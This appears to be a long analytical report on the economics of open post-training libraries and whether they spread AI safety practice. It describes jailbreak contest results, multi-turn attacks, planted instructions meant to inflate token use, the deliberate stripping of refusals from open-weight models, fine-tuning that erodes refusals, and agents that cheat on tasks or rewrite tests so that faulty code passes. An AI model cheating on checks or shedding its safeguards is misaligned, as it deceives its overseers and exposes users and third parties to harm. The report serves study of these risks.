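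ByteDance's own use of verl better explains why it released the library. According to verl's project page, the company used it to train Seed-Thinking-v1.5, a reasoning model that scored 86.7 on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest. ByteDance therefore had to pay for most of the code whether or not it published any. After the release, outsiders added methods, fixed bugs and wrote support for more chips. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, was also trained with verl, and its code was published in verl's repository, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has a reason to learn the library. Shared maintenance and learning from outsiders explain the release well, and recruitment is probably another reason.

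GitHub stars are a poor measure of use, since people star a project much as they bookmark a page. In Hugging Face's comparison from the end of March, TRL had fewer stars than verl but 3 million monthly downloads, against verl's 101,600. LLaMA-Factory had 69,000 stars and only 25,600 monthly downloads. Downloads are also an imperfect measure, because automated systems may install the same library hundreds of times a day, and the count leaves out teams that copy verl directly from GitHub.

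### Hugging Face and the users it found it had

TRL fits the complement theory better. It can load models and datasets from Hugging Face's model-sharing site and upload the results there. In Hugging Face's own comparison, only TRL and LLaMA-Factory fully support this. Each model trained with TRL may add a page and files to the site and bring in more visitors. Sacra, an investment research firm, lists referral payments from cloud partners among Hugging Face's sources of income, and The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models* describes a newer business in storage for companies.

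TRL began as research code more than six years ago and now covers over 75 post-training methods. Other projects, including Unsloth and Axolotl, built tools on it that could break when Hugging Face renamed a setting or changed a default. With version 1.0 in March 2026, Hugging Face promised to keep the main methods stable and put newer ones in an experimental section that can change without warning.

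That promise restricts Hugging Face, but it also makes TRL safer to build on. Intel promised restraint to the makers of complementary products for the same reason.

Several firms that gain from open models once shared the cost of supporting Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *AI model hub Hugging Face exploring sale at $13B valuation* lists NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, Intel, Qualcomm and IBM among the investors in its $235 million funding round in 2023. They hoped to profit from their shares, but the arrangement also resembled the kind of consortium that Lerner and Tirole had in mind.

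NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face would replace that group with one owner. According to SiliconANGLE, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, defended the sale, arguing that power in AI is concentrating in companies that sell access to closed models and that an open site counteracts this. He has a point about closed models, but NVIDIA would also own TRL, which would then serve mainly to sell chips.

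### Meta's retreat and return

Meta began torchtune in late 2023. In *The future of torchtune*, one of its developers, writing as ebsmothers, recalled that the team wanted to make fine-tuning accessible when many people could not afford to rent GPUs. More than 150 people contributed, and the library grew to 21 ready-made recipes. Meta had no cloud or chip to sell to torchtune's users. It could hope that they would improve PyTorch and the tools around Llama, its family of open-weight models, but ebsmothers mentions only PyTorch's mission of wider access.

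In the same 2025 notice, the team said it would stop active development immediately, but promised critical fixes for the rest of that year and a new library for larger runs. PyTorch introduced the successor, torchforge, in October 2025 and warned that it was experimental. By mid-2026 Meta had paused torchforge too and moved the work to TorchTitan, its software for training large models, according to SourcePulse's *torchforge* and the GPU rental company Spheron. A team that followed Meta's advice each time would have learned three libraries in about two years.

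Many people kept using torchtune after Meta stopped developing it. In March 2026, eleven months after its last release, it still had about 371,000 downloads a month, more than verl. Users could keep the code but got no new features. In May, several of its developers described the finished work in a paper, *torchtune* (Obozov, Griot and colleagues, 2026). Meta had little to gain by then, which suggests that engineers also want credit for what they build.

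Meta's policy on models changed even faster. It had been releasing Llama's weights since February 2023, but Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported on 8 April that its new model, Muse Spark, would be closed. Meta's shares rose 6% that day, though investors may have liked the model more than the decision to keep it closed, since Llama's last versions had disappointed many users. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would include open models.

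He kept the promise four months later with the release of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay alongside it, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. Nolan suggests Meta had other reasons too. Its recent models had trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and openness could set the company apart and win it political support.

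On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta recommends TorchTitan for further training and says it gave the model extra safety post-training because the weights are public. The licence has "limited commercial terms", which Meta says let many developers use the model for free. Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

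Accounts from early 2026 that say Meta abandoned open models are therefore out of date, but Meta did not simply return to its old policy. When it announced in August that it would release Muse Spark's weights, Muse Spark was its most advanced model on the market. By the time the weights came out, Meta had a stronger model to keep closed. Meta also now offers developers its own hosted models, so releasing its best one would cost it more than it did in Llama's early days. This roughly matches the theory's prediction that the more a firm can earn from a product, the less willing it is to give it away.

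Developers who had downloaded Llama kept it throughout, but they could not rely on Meta for a better version the next year.

### What Tinker leaves to the customer

Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, sells part of the training process through a service called Tinker. Customers write the training loop as an ordinary program for a single processor, and Tinker spreads the heavy calculation over many of the company's GPUs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker became available to everyone that December.

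One round of GRPO would go like this:

1. The customer's program sends Tinker a question and asks for four answers.
2. Tinker's GPUs run the model and return them.
3. The program scores the answers by its own rule and works out their advantages.
4. The program sends these back, and Tinker calculates how the weights should change.
5. The program tells Tinker to make the change, and from time to time to save a copy.

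The customer decides what the model learns and, as VentureBeat described it, controls training directly without having to run the hardware. Simpler services accept a file of examples and return a trained model, so their customers can't invent a new method or change the training loop.

Tinker keeps its costs down with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves that table unchanged and trains two thin ones, perhaps 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product it adds to the original. The two thin tables together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many as the original. As The Decoder explains, this allows several customers' training runs to share the same hardware. The runs can use a single copy of the main model, with a small set of changes for each customer.

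Tinker's customers pay per million tokens, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, and can download what they have trained. A customer who leaves keeps the model but must replace the calls to Tinker in their program. The free example code is a complement to the service, since it is of little use without it.

### Closed models that customers can no longer tune

Companies with closed models have also let customers pay to adapt those models without receiving the weights. OpenAI is ending its self-serve version of this service. It stopped accepting new users on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it closed the service to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027.

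Existing tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. It will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with all their tuned versions, on 14 January, so a customer who finished tuning GPT-4.1 on 5 January could use the result for nine days. In a forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money and computing spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would go to waste. They will, though the team will still have the training data and whatever it learned.

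OpenAI recommends a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, as the replacement. Newer models follow instructions better, so many customers may get what they want from a detailed prompt. Those who trained a model to do something a prompt can't will have to start again, probably with an open-weight model.

Google and Anthropic had not followed OpenAI when Tessl, a software company, reviewed the market after the May announcement. Business customers could still tune Gemini through Google's cloud and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Few Claude models have been available for tuning, and when Amazon opened the service in 2024, it covered only Claude 3 Haiku, a small model. Customers of either company cannot take the weights elsewhere, so they depend on that company as OpenAI's customers depended on OpenAI.

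### How the firms compare with the predictions

If firms release tools to sell something else, we would expect them to have a suitable paid product, adapt the tool to it, and maintain the tool only while it helps sell that product. These predictions do not cover Amazon and the closed-model companies, because they charge for tuning itself.

| Firm | Has a suitable paid product and gives up little? | Does the tool favour that product? | Has support lasted? |
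|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2025 |
| Huawei | Yes | Yes | Too early to say |
| AMD | Yes | Its own additions do | Yes, so far |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Passed to a foundation |
| ByteDance | Partly | No | Yes, with outside help |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes, for six years |
| Meta | No | No | No, two libraries stopped |
| Thinking Machines | Yes | Yes | Too early to say |

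The remaining prediction is that firms with larger market shares spend more. There is little evidence to test this, because none of these firms publishes what its library costs. NVIDIA seems to do the most, as expected. Huawei built a complete library despite its small share of the world market, but its share is much larger in China, where US restrictions limit its main competitor. AMD's case suggests that a chip maker with a low market share can still benefit from spending a little on code that helps only its own chips.

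Google, Huawei and AMD put their effort into their own hardware. None has spent years funding work to make a free library run equally well on rivals' chips. Such funding would have been the clearest evidence against the theory.

ByteDance and Meta do not fit the theory that firms release free tools to help sell their other products. ByteDance released a library that does little for its cloud business and kept improving it, but its own need for the software is enough to explain this. Meta had no product to sell to torchtune's users. Its decision to stop developing the library seems consistent with the theory, since it gained little from it, but Meta replaced the library with another free one each time. Microsoft fits only partly, because DeepSpeed-Chat helped every cloud company that rents out GPUs.

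The theory that firms release these tools to sell chips or cloud computing fits the chip makers better than the wider field. Of the 16 libraries that Hugging Face surveyed, seven came from organisations that sell or rent computing power: NVIDIA, Google, Alibaba, ByteDance, CoreWeave and Prime Intellect, which made two. The other nine came from university groups, the nonprofit Allen Institute and companies such as ServiceNow, which sells business software. The survey included only libraries with one particular design. The sales motive helps explain why a firm tunes a library for certain machines, but plenty of free libraries would exist without it.

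## Whether the tools spread safety practice

A post-training library spreads safety practice only if its maker includes some. A firm that sells chips needs its free tools to make training easy, whether or not the trained models are safe. NVIDIA's introductory example for NeMo RL trains a model to be better at mathematics but doesn't train it to refuse harmful requests.

Default settings would reach the most people, including developers who never think about safety. A library could give a model 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests before and after training, then print how many of each the model refused. A hospital that accidentally weakened its model's refusals would find out the same day. But Zhang and colleagues compared 14 libraries and listed no risk checks for any of them.

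Other ways of passing on safety practice require more work from the developer, who has to mix a safety dataset into the training data or fix the problems an evaluation reveals. A guard model needs no further training, but it adds cost and delay to every request. A safety recipe combines these steps, so a team can test a model, train it on safety data, test it again and put a guard model in front of it.

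### The guidance and Model Risk Bench

The fullest recent example is the joint guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026 for companies that run open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced it on Microsoft's security blog as a shared set of risk categories, evaluations and controls. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the two firms want companies to verify a model's origin before testing it and then add their own safety controls. The order makes sense because test results mean little if somebody has tampered with the copy the company later deploys.

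The list of risks has five areas. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, worked on it with NVIDIA and Microsoft and released its own safety ranking alongside it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) gives examples from each area and marks the ones that the ranking leaves for later:

| Area | Examples of risks | Does the first ranking test them? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Help with hacking, malicious tool calls, extracting a model's safety policy | Only help with hacking |
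| Data protection | Disclosing personal or training data, model theft | No |
| Content | Self-harm, child safety, weapons of mass destruction and explosives, non-consensual sexual imagery | All except the imagery |
| Human–AI interaction | Deception, dark patterns, sycophancy | No |
| Bias | Profiling people, marginalisation | No |

On 1 December NVIDIA turned the guidance into software called Model Risk Bench. Its code is on GitHub, according to Techkoll's *Nvidia presenterar modellfamiljen Nemotron 4 och en testsvit för modellrisker* (2026). The security firm Alice supplied seven open datasets made from real attacks, and Gray Swan, which runs public contests to break AI models' safeguards, supplied a dozen tests. The Chinese portal 凤凰网's *助力AI管控* (2026) reports that Cisco contributed models and tools for code security, content safety, checking tool calls, protecting personal information,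 and tracing a model's origin.

NVIDIA is also working with Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. They are developing monitors that check a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, for signs of harmful intent. These monitors could allow developers a more precise intervention than a refusal, which stops the whole answer. Outsiders can build them only for models whose internals they can inspect, so open weights make this kind of safety work easier.

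A company that follows the whole process chooses a model, tests it, post-trains it to reduce any weaknesses found, and tests it again. It can then deploy the result with NIM, NVIDIA's paid software for running models. The free safety tools lead companies to the same paid product as the free training tools, although the process does not require NIM.

### What Scale changed in Nemotron

*Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, used post-training to address four of the listed risks in two of NVIDIA's open models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30 billion parameters) and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt (74 billion). Scale chose areas where open models scored badly or no public benchmark existed.

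It illustrates the need with the example of an analyst at a defence agency whose network has no outside connection. The analyst asks the model to summarise public reports on an accident at a chemical plant. Another request, presented as a training exercise, is for instructions on causing such an accident. No provider can filter requests on a closed network, so the model itself has to answer the first request and refuse the second.

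To address this kind of misuse, Scale fine-tuned Lightning on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts written by its own specialists. It then used open-weight models to generate more tasks and examples of reasoning, and trained Lightning further with DPO, which trains directly on preferred and rejected answers. The test was FORTRESS, Scale's benchmark of 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them.

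The second risk was profiling, in which a model sorts people by inferred traits, such as national origin or religion. A company may reasonably ask a model to rank job candidates by interview score, but not to flag the ones who are probably foreign-born. Scale wrote 260 profiling requests and paired each with a lawful version that left out the profiling. It trained Bolt with NeMo RL and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits the size of updates at the level of whole answers instead of single tokens.

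Scale also trained Bolt to ignore planted instructions meant to make it generate text needlessly and run up the bill.

| Risk and model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, Lightning with thinking on | Risk score, lower is better | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Dangerous requests, Lightning with thinking off | Risk score, lower is better | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Profiling, Bolt | Requests declined at the first attempt | 8% | 59% |
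| Wasted tokens, Bolt | Planted instructions ignored | 47% | 93% |

Switching on "thinking", where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, lowered Lightning's risk score more than the safety training did. The model without safety training scored 25.8 with thinking on, lower than the trained model's 38.1 with thinking off. Many developers switch thinking off to save time and money, and doing so after the training would raise the risk score by more than the training had lowered it.

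For the fourth risk, people's overreliance on a model, Scale gives no scores from before and after training. It reports that Lightning pointed out a missing fact 86% of the time with thinking on and 37% with thinking off. This supports leaving thinking on, but doesn't show that post-training helped.

The training caused some needless refusals. Lightning's risk score with thinking on fell from 25.8 to 20.8 after the supervised stage alone, with no increase in these refusals. The later stages lowered the score to 15.3, but the share of harmless prompts that the model refused rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many requests are dangerous. If a team sends 1,000 requests on sensitive subjects and only ten are dangerous, the model would refuse about 124 of the other 990 instead of 79. The team would get 45 more needless refusals in exchange for safer answers to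 ten requests. The trade would be much better for a public chatbot under constant attack. The harmless prompts in FORTRESS look dangerous, so the model should wrongly refuse a smaller share of everyday requests.

Bolt lost less usefulness in training. It completed 99.8% of the lawful twins both before and after, and its scores for following instructions stayed within the margin of error. After training, it refused slightly more harmless requests on one other benchmark and left slightly more questions unanswered on a test of bias. Lightning's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, did not fall.

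Scale needed only 27 GPU-hours to train Bolt against profiling, at a cost of about $186, which a small firm can afford. Scale's staff also had to write pairs of requests and devise a way to score the answers, which probably cost far more. A free dataset or test saves a small team this work, so it may help more than a faster library.

Scale sells this kind of data, so it had an interest in good results, and it wrote both the training material and the main tests. A model can improve on a test because its training resembled the questions. For profiling, Scale tested Bolt on two subjects it had kept out of the training data, tenant screening and enforcement. Bolt declined 54% of those requests, close to its overall rate of 59%, so it had learned something general. Overall, it still failed to decline about two in five profiling requests.

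### Earlier recipes and guard models

NVIDIA published a safety recipe in 2025. It starts with garak, a free program that sends a model many known kinds of attack and records which ones work. Developers compare the results with their company's limits, train the model on NVIDIA's safety datasets, and deploy it behind NeMo Guardrails. Model Risk Bench keeps this order but adds a shared list of risks and tests from other firms.

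NeMo Guardrails, which NVIDIA first released in 2023, sits between the user and the model. In a hospital's chatbot, for example, it can check a patient's message before the model receives it and check the reply before the patient sees it. The hospital can also add its own rules, such as one that keeps the chatbot from discussing legal claims. The checks often rely on a guard model, and NVIDIA trained one such model on its Aegis 2.0 data, about 34,000 exchanges between people and language models, labeled by type of hazard. NVIDIA's general training data is far larger, with 10 trillion language training tokens in its January 2026 release alone.

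Other firms have released similar guard models. Meta's Llama Guard, from December 2023, checks prompts and answers against a list of hazards that developers can edit. Google's ShieldGemma, from 2024, checks for sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. IBM's Granite Guardian also checks whether an answer agrees with the documents a model was supposed to use, which matters to businesses even when no one intends harm.

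OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reasons about whether a message breaks a policy that the developer has written. A hospital could let its pharmacists ask about fatal doses but block the same questions on its public site. If a guard model instead uses a fixed list of prohibited content, the firm that trained it makes most of these decisions, though a developer who has never written a safety policy may prefer that.

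As the theory of complements predicts, OpenAI gives up little by releasing a free guard model, because the model does not compete with its paid ones.

A guard model keeps working when later fine-tuning weakens the main model's refusals. It protects a hospital from its users' bad requests, but has no effect when someone runs the main model at home without it. Refusal training still applies in that case because it is part of the main model's weights, at least until someone changes them.

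### How many developers use them

Nobody seems to have counted how many downstream developers run safety training or even a safety test. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, writes that many organisations adopt open-weight models for their lower cost, privacy and control without dealing with the risks. This judgement is plausible but not based on measurement.

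Some indirect evidence comes from model cards, the descriptions that developers post with their models on Hugging Face. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 of them in *What's documented in AI?* and found that developers filled in the sections on training most consistently and left those on limitations and evaluation blank far more often. Some developers surely test their models without documenting it, but a team choosing a model to build on often cannot tell whether anyone has tested it.

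The leading developers have also ignored most of the free tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review by Röttger and colleagues that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Developers and evaluators had used only 12 of them on state-of-the-art models by March 2024. One reason may be that many of the benchmarks overlapped or were poor. *HELM Safety* ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models because developers had each been choosing their own tests. There were evidently enough benchmarks already, and another free collection will not by itself get people to use them.

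Model Risk Bench is less than a week old, so it has no record of use yet. Downloads would be poor evidence of safety practice anyway, because developers can use the same harmful prompts to teach a model to refuse or, with different answers, to comply. A more informative study would be to test a few hundred popular fine-tuned models against the models they came from and ask the developers what they had checked. If models built with a safety recipe kept more of the original refusals than models from similar teams that did not use one, that would be good evidence that the recipes work in practice.

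NVIDIA's own models show that a firm can supply safety tools and still have weak safeguards. In a Gray Swan contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, thousands of people tried to make AI models misbehave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the easiest of 24 models to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3%. If each attempt on a model had the same chance of success, independent of the others, ten tries would break the NVIDIA model about 70% of the time and the OpenAI model about 3% of the time.

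Real attackers learn from each failure, so these two figures are only a rough guide. Providers' filters may also have protected some of the closed models. The contest shows how much room there was for improvement in the month before NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench. It does not show that Scale's method fails, because Scale trained different Nemotron models.

### What alignment researchers use

Alignment researchers use free post-training tools, mostly general-purpose ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that models they fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained their open-weight models with Unsloth, a free library built on Hugging Face's TRL. In the same year, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control, used Tinker to train the open-weight model Qwen3-32B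 on control problems with reinforcement learning. Scale used NeMo RL for its profiling experiment, though Scale is NVIDIA's partner and had other reasons to choose the tool.

Three cases are too few to show which library researchers prefer or how much work depends on these tools. They suggest, however, that a tool can help safety research without containing anything about safety. Betley and colleagues needed an inexpensive way to train a model badly on purpose, and a library that required refusal training would have hindered them. Their results help other developers only if somebody turns them into a warning or a test. Such research takes longer to help developers than releasing a guard model does, but it can uncover risks that nobody had thought to list.

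### Which risks make the list

The Microsoft–NVIDIA list covers what a company's security and legal staff already worry about, such as leaked records, malicious tool calls and discriminatory decisions. It also includes deception, but lists it with sycophancy and dark patterns (designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make). The term therefore probably refers to a model that misleads its users, not one that hides its behaviour from the developers who test it.

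The published examples do not include loss of control, though Artificial Analysis says they are not exhaustive. Gray Swan's tracker has five areas that closely match those on the list, plus four it calls catastrophic: chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For loss of control, it measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

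Such behaviour is therefore measurable, and it matters to businesses too, because a software company will lose money if its agent rewrites the tests to make faulty code pass. Cheating could easily be added to a future version of the list for commercial reasons alone. A company seems less likely to pay to find out whether its model would resist being shut down, as long as the model does its work.

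Artificial Analysis limited its first ranking to harms that almost everyone condemns, so it covers less than the list. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context. This is a sensible start, because a score is of little use if people cannot agree on the correct answers. But buyers will see the score and may never read the list, so developers have more reason to work on refusing weapons requests than on avoiding deception.

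The testing methods also leave gaps. MLCommons, an industry consortium, warns that its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* uses single artificial prompts, covers only the hazards on its own list, and grades a system relative to other available models, so a good grade doesn't mean that the system is free of risk. Single prompts can miss many weaknesses. When Cisco attacked eight open-weight models, including ones from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, its attacks succeeded two to ten times as often over several turns as in a single turn. Cisco sells the testing platform it used, so it had a reason to publish alarming figures, but real attackers can also use several turns.

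Another weakness of published tests is that developers can train on them. Alice's seven datasets are open, so a developer could train a model to pass them without making it safer in general. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private for this reason, but outsiders then cannot check whether the questions are fair.

### Whether customers get only the safety they pay for

Critics can object that vendors supply only the safety their customers will pay for. Suppose a hospital's model has a 1% chance each year of leaking records, which would cost the hospital $5 million. The hospital should pay up to $50,000 a year to remove that risk. Suppose the model also has a one in ten million chance each year of helping someone cause $10 billion of damage elsewhere. The expected harm is $1,000 a year, but almost none of it falls on the hospital, so the hospital has little financial reason to prevent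 it. Across 100,000 such models, the expected harm would be $100 million a year, and no single customer would ask a vendor to prevent it.

The firms behind Model Risk Bench have things to sell. Cisco sells AI security, Scale sells data, and NVIDIA sells chips and NIM. ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026) reports that in September NVIDIA had released another software platform, intended to prevent security incidents like those AI firms had recently disclosed. Artificial Analysis began with the harms its industry partners considered most worrying, so vendors influenced the ranking as well as the list.

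NVIDIA also has a political interest in these tools. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* (July 2026), it asked regulators to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and argued against blanket restrictions. That argument is easier to make when free safety tools exist, whether or not many people use them. NVIDIA also tells developers, correctly, that open models can be safe when teams evaluate the whole system, apply controls and keep checking it, but this leaves the work to the customer.

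The objection explains less than it seems to. The first ranking includes weapons and child safety but leaves data leaks for later, even though leaks cost customers money directly. Scale also trained Lightning against national security risks that a typical business would never face. Commercial motives can still explain these choices, because some of NVIDIA's customers are defence agencies and no firm wants its model in a news story about a bomb. But if reputation and government buyers count as customer demand, vendors will cover many harms to outsiders. The risks they leave uncovered will then mostly be ones that are hard to see or have not yet caused a scandal.

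Defenders of the vendors can reply that customers would otherwise have had less. Scale had to write its own profiling test, and a small insurer probably would not have done so. Outsiders can also examine and attack open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* acknowledges this advantage alongside the models' particular dangers. A vendor that publishes its tests lets critics see what is missing and add to them.

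This reply is convincing for teams with no safety staff, provided they run the tests. It is weaker for a large bank, which would have hired people to look for risks anyway. If the bank came to define a safe model as one that passes in all five areas, those people might stop looking for other risks.

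## Whether the tools make safety training easier to lose or remove

A developer can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model on thousands of its doctors' replies to patients. The replies are harmless, but none of them is a refusal. Afterwards the model may give better medical answers but also help with requests it used to refuse. Free tools lead more people to fine-tune models, so this can happen more often.

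### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Supervised fine-tuning makes the example answers more likely, but nothing in the calculation preserves how the model responds to other requests. For example, a model uses the same weights to give medical advice and to refuse harmful requests, so an update that improves the advice can weaken the refusals.

Refusals may be especially easy to damage. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that refusals depend on a small set of patterns in the weights, which training for another task can overwrite. Other researchers doubt that safety and ability separate so neatly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the link between a harmful request and the refusal it should trigger. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in models that process sound, which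 could still detect harm after fine-tuning but refused less often. If this is generally true, the model can still recognize dangerous requests, and a developer should be able to restore its refusals with much less work than it took to create them.

### Losses in older and newer models

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues first measured how fine-tuning weakens safety training in models that people were using. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested them before and after with 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat.

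Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on up to five kinds of harmless data and measured refusals on seven benchmarks. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that each model refused at first, and the change in percentage points after each kind of training:

| Model | Refused at first | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
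|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 cases, by about 23 percentage points on average. Training on mathematics lowered them only slightly. Training on code barely changed Qwen3's rate but cut Llama 3.2's from 78.1% to 13.6%, so a developer cannot predict the drop from the subject of the training data alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

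Relying on one safety test is also risky. After medical training, Llama 3.1 refused 79.5% of the requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another. Separately, Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusals on general safety tests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, which a bank might accept. But on prompts about fair lending, the share of answers that cited traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67% to 96%. Since the model already handled those prompts badly before the training, the bank would have needed a lending test both before and after it.

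Counting refusals can also miss changes in a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini still refused most harmful requests after fine-tuning, but its answers to the rest could be more toxic.

Results for models that developers have published are more mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. Both medical models scored lower on safety, with 4.50 against 5.60 for the 8-billion-parameter pair and 4.85 against 6.40 for the 32-billion pair. However, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found no consistent difference, with seven of the medical models breaking safety rules less often. The makers of those 14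 models used different data and methods, and some may have included safety examples, whereas Seth and colleagues used one recipe throughout. Models therefore commonly lose refusals, but developers can avoid this.

### Whether reinforcement learning does less damage

Much of the work on libraries such as NeMo RL goes into reinforcement learning, which may weaken refusals less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Amazon researchers, examined models trained on mathematics and programming with rewards that a program can check. The researchers gave the models 1,418 unsafe prompts before and after training. The share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points on average after reinforcement learning and rose by 25 after supervised fine-tuning.

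Their explanation is that this kind of training makes successful answers more likely, which affects safety only if success and safety are related. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 90% of both the correct and the wrong ones are safe. Making correct answers more common leaves the safe share at 90%. Now suppose 80% of the correct answers and all of the wrong ones are safe. The safe share starts at 90% but falls towards 80% as the model gets better at the task. That could happen when a model earns its reward by cheating, which other experiments have linked to wider misbehaviour.

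Cho and colleagues' detailed scores are less reassuring than their average. Two of the six models trained with reinforcement learning started from a mathematics model that gave harmful answers to about 60% of the prompts, and both improved a lot. The other four got worse, by 0.6 to 4 percentage points. The comparison includes only two supervised models, which other teams had trained on their own data. Still, every model built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers more often than the original, which did so on about 10% of the prompts. The rate was 14% after reinforcement learning, and 25% and 44% in the two supervised versions.

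A finished reasoning model may still be unsafe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (November 2026) reports an audit in which two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to about 55% of prompts on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Small Qwen2.5 and Llama chat models did so on 11% to 22% of prompts. The audit compared released models, which differ in size and in how much safety training they received, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

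### How common modified models are

People also remove refusals on purpose, and on open-weight models this is cheap. Many of them publish the results.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards. By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each), with 43.1 million recorded downloads. He tested 20 of the models on 50 unsafe requests, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

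Hugging Face's download figure does not show how many people use the models, since someone who rents a new machine each week may download the same model every time. At the time of the survey, one ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as all 8,608 repositories combined. The search terms also included "roleplay", which may have brought in models that nobody had altered to remove safeguards.

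*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a newer count by the security firm 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and lists 12,360 repositories. Of these, 3,471 are original modified models and 8,164 are compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. A language model sorted the search results, and nobody checked its accuracy. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, so the 12,360 listed made up about 0.5%.

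That is a small share, but anyone who wants such a model needs only one good one. Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, often on other people's accounts, so deleting the original does not remove the model from circulation. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend these models, and its classifier labelled 411 of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. The American radio station WYSU (2026) reports that members of the US House of Representatives saw a demonstration of modified models in April, and adds that it is hard to measure how people use models that run on their own computers.

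Accidental losses are harder to count, because a developer who doesn't know that a model has lost its refusals won't mention it in the model's description. Many models could have been affected. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that supervised fine-tunes accounted for 21% of downloads, though some of these may be the original developers' own chat models, with their safety training intact.

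### What vendors' tools add

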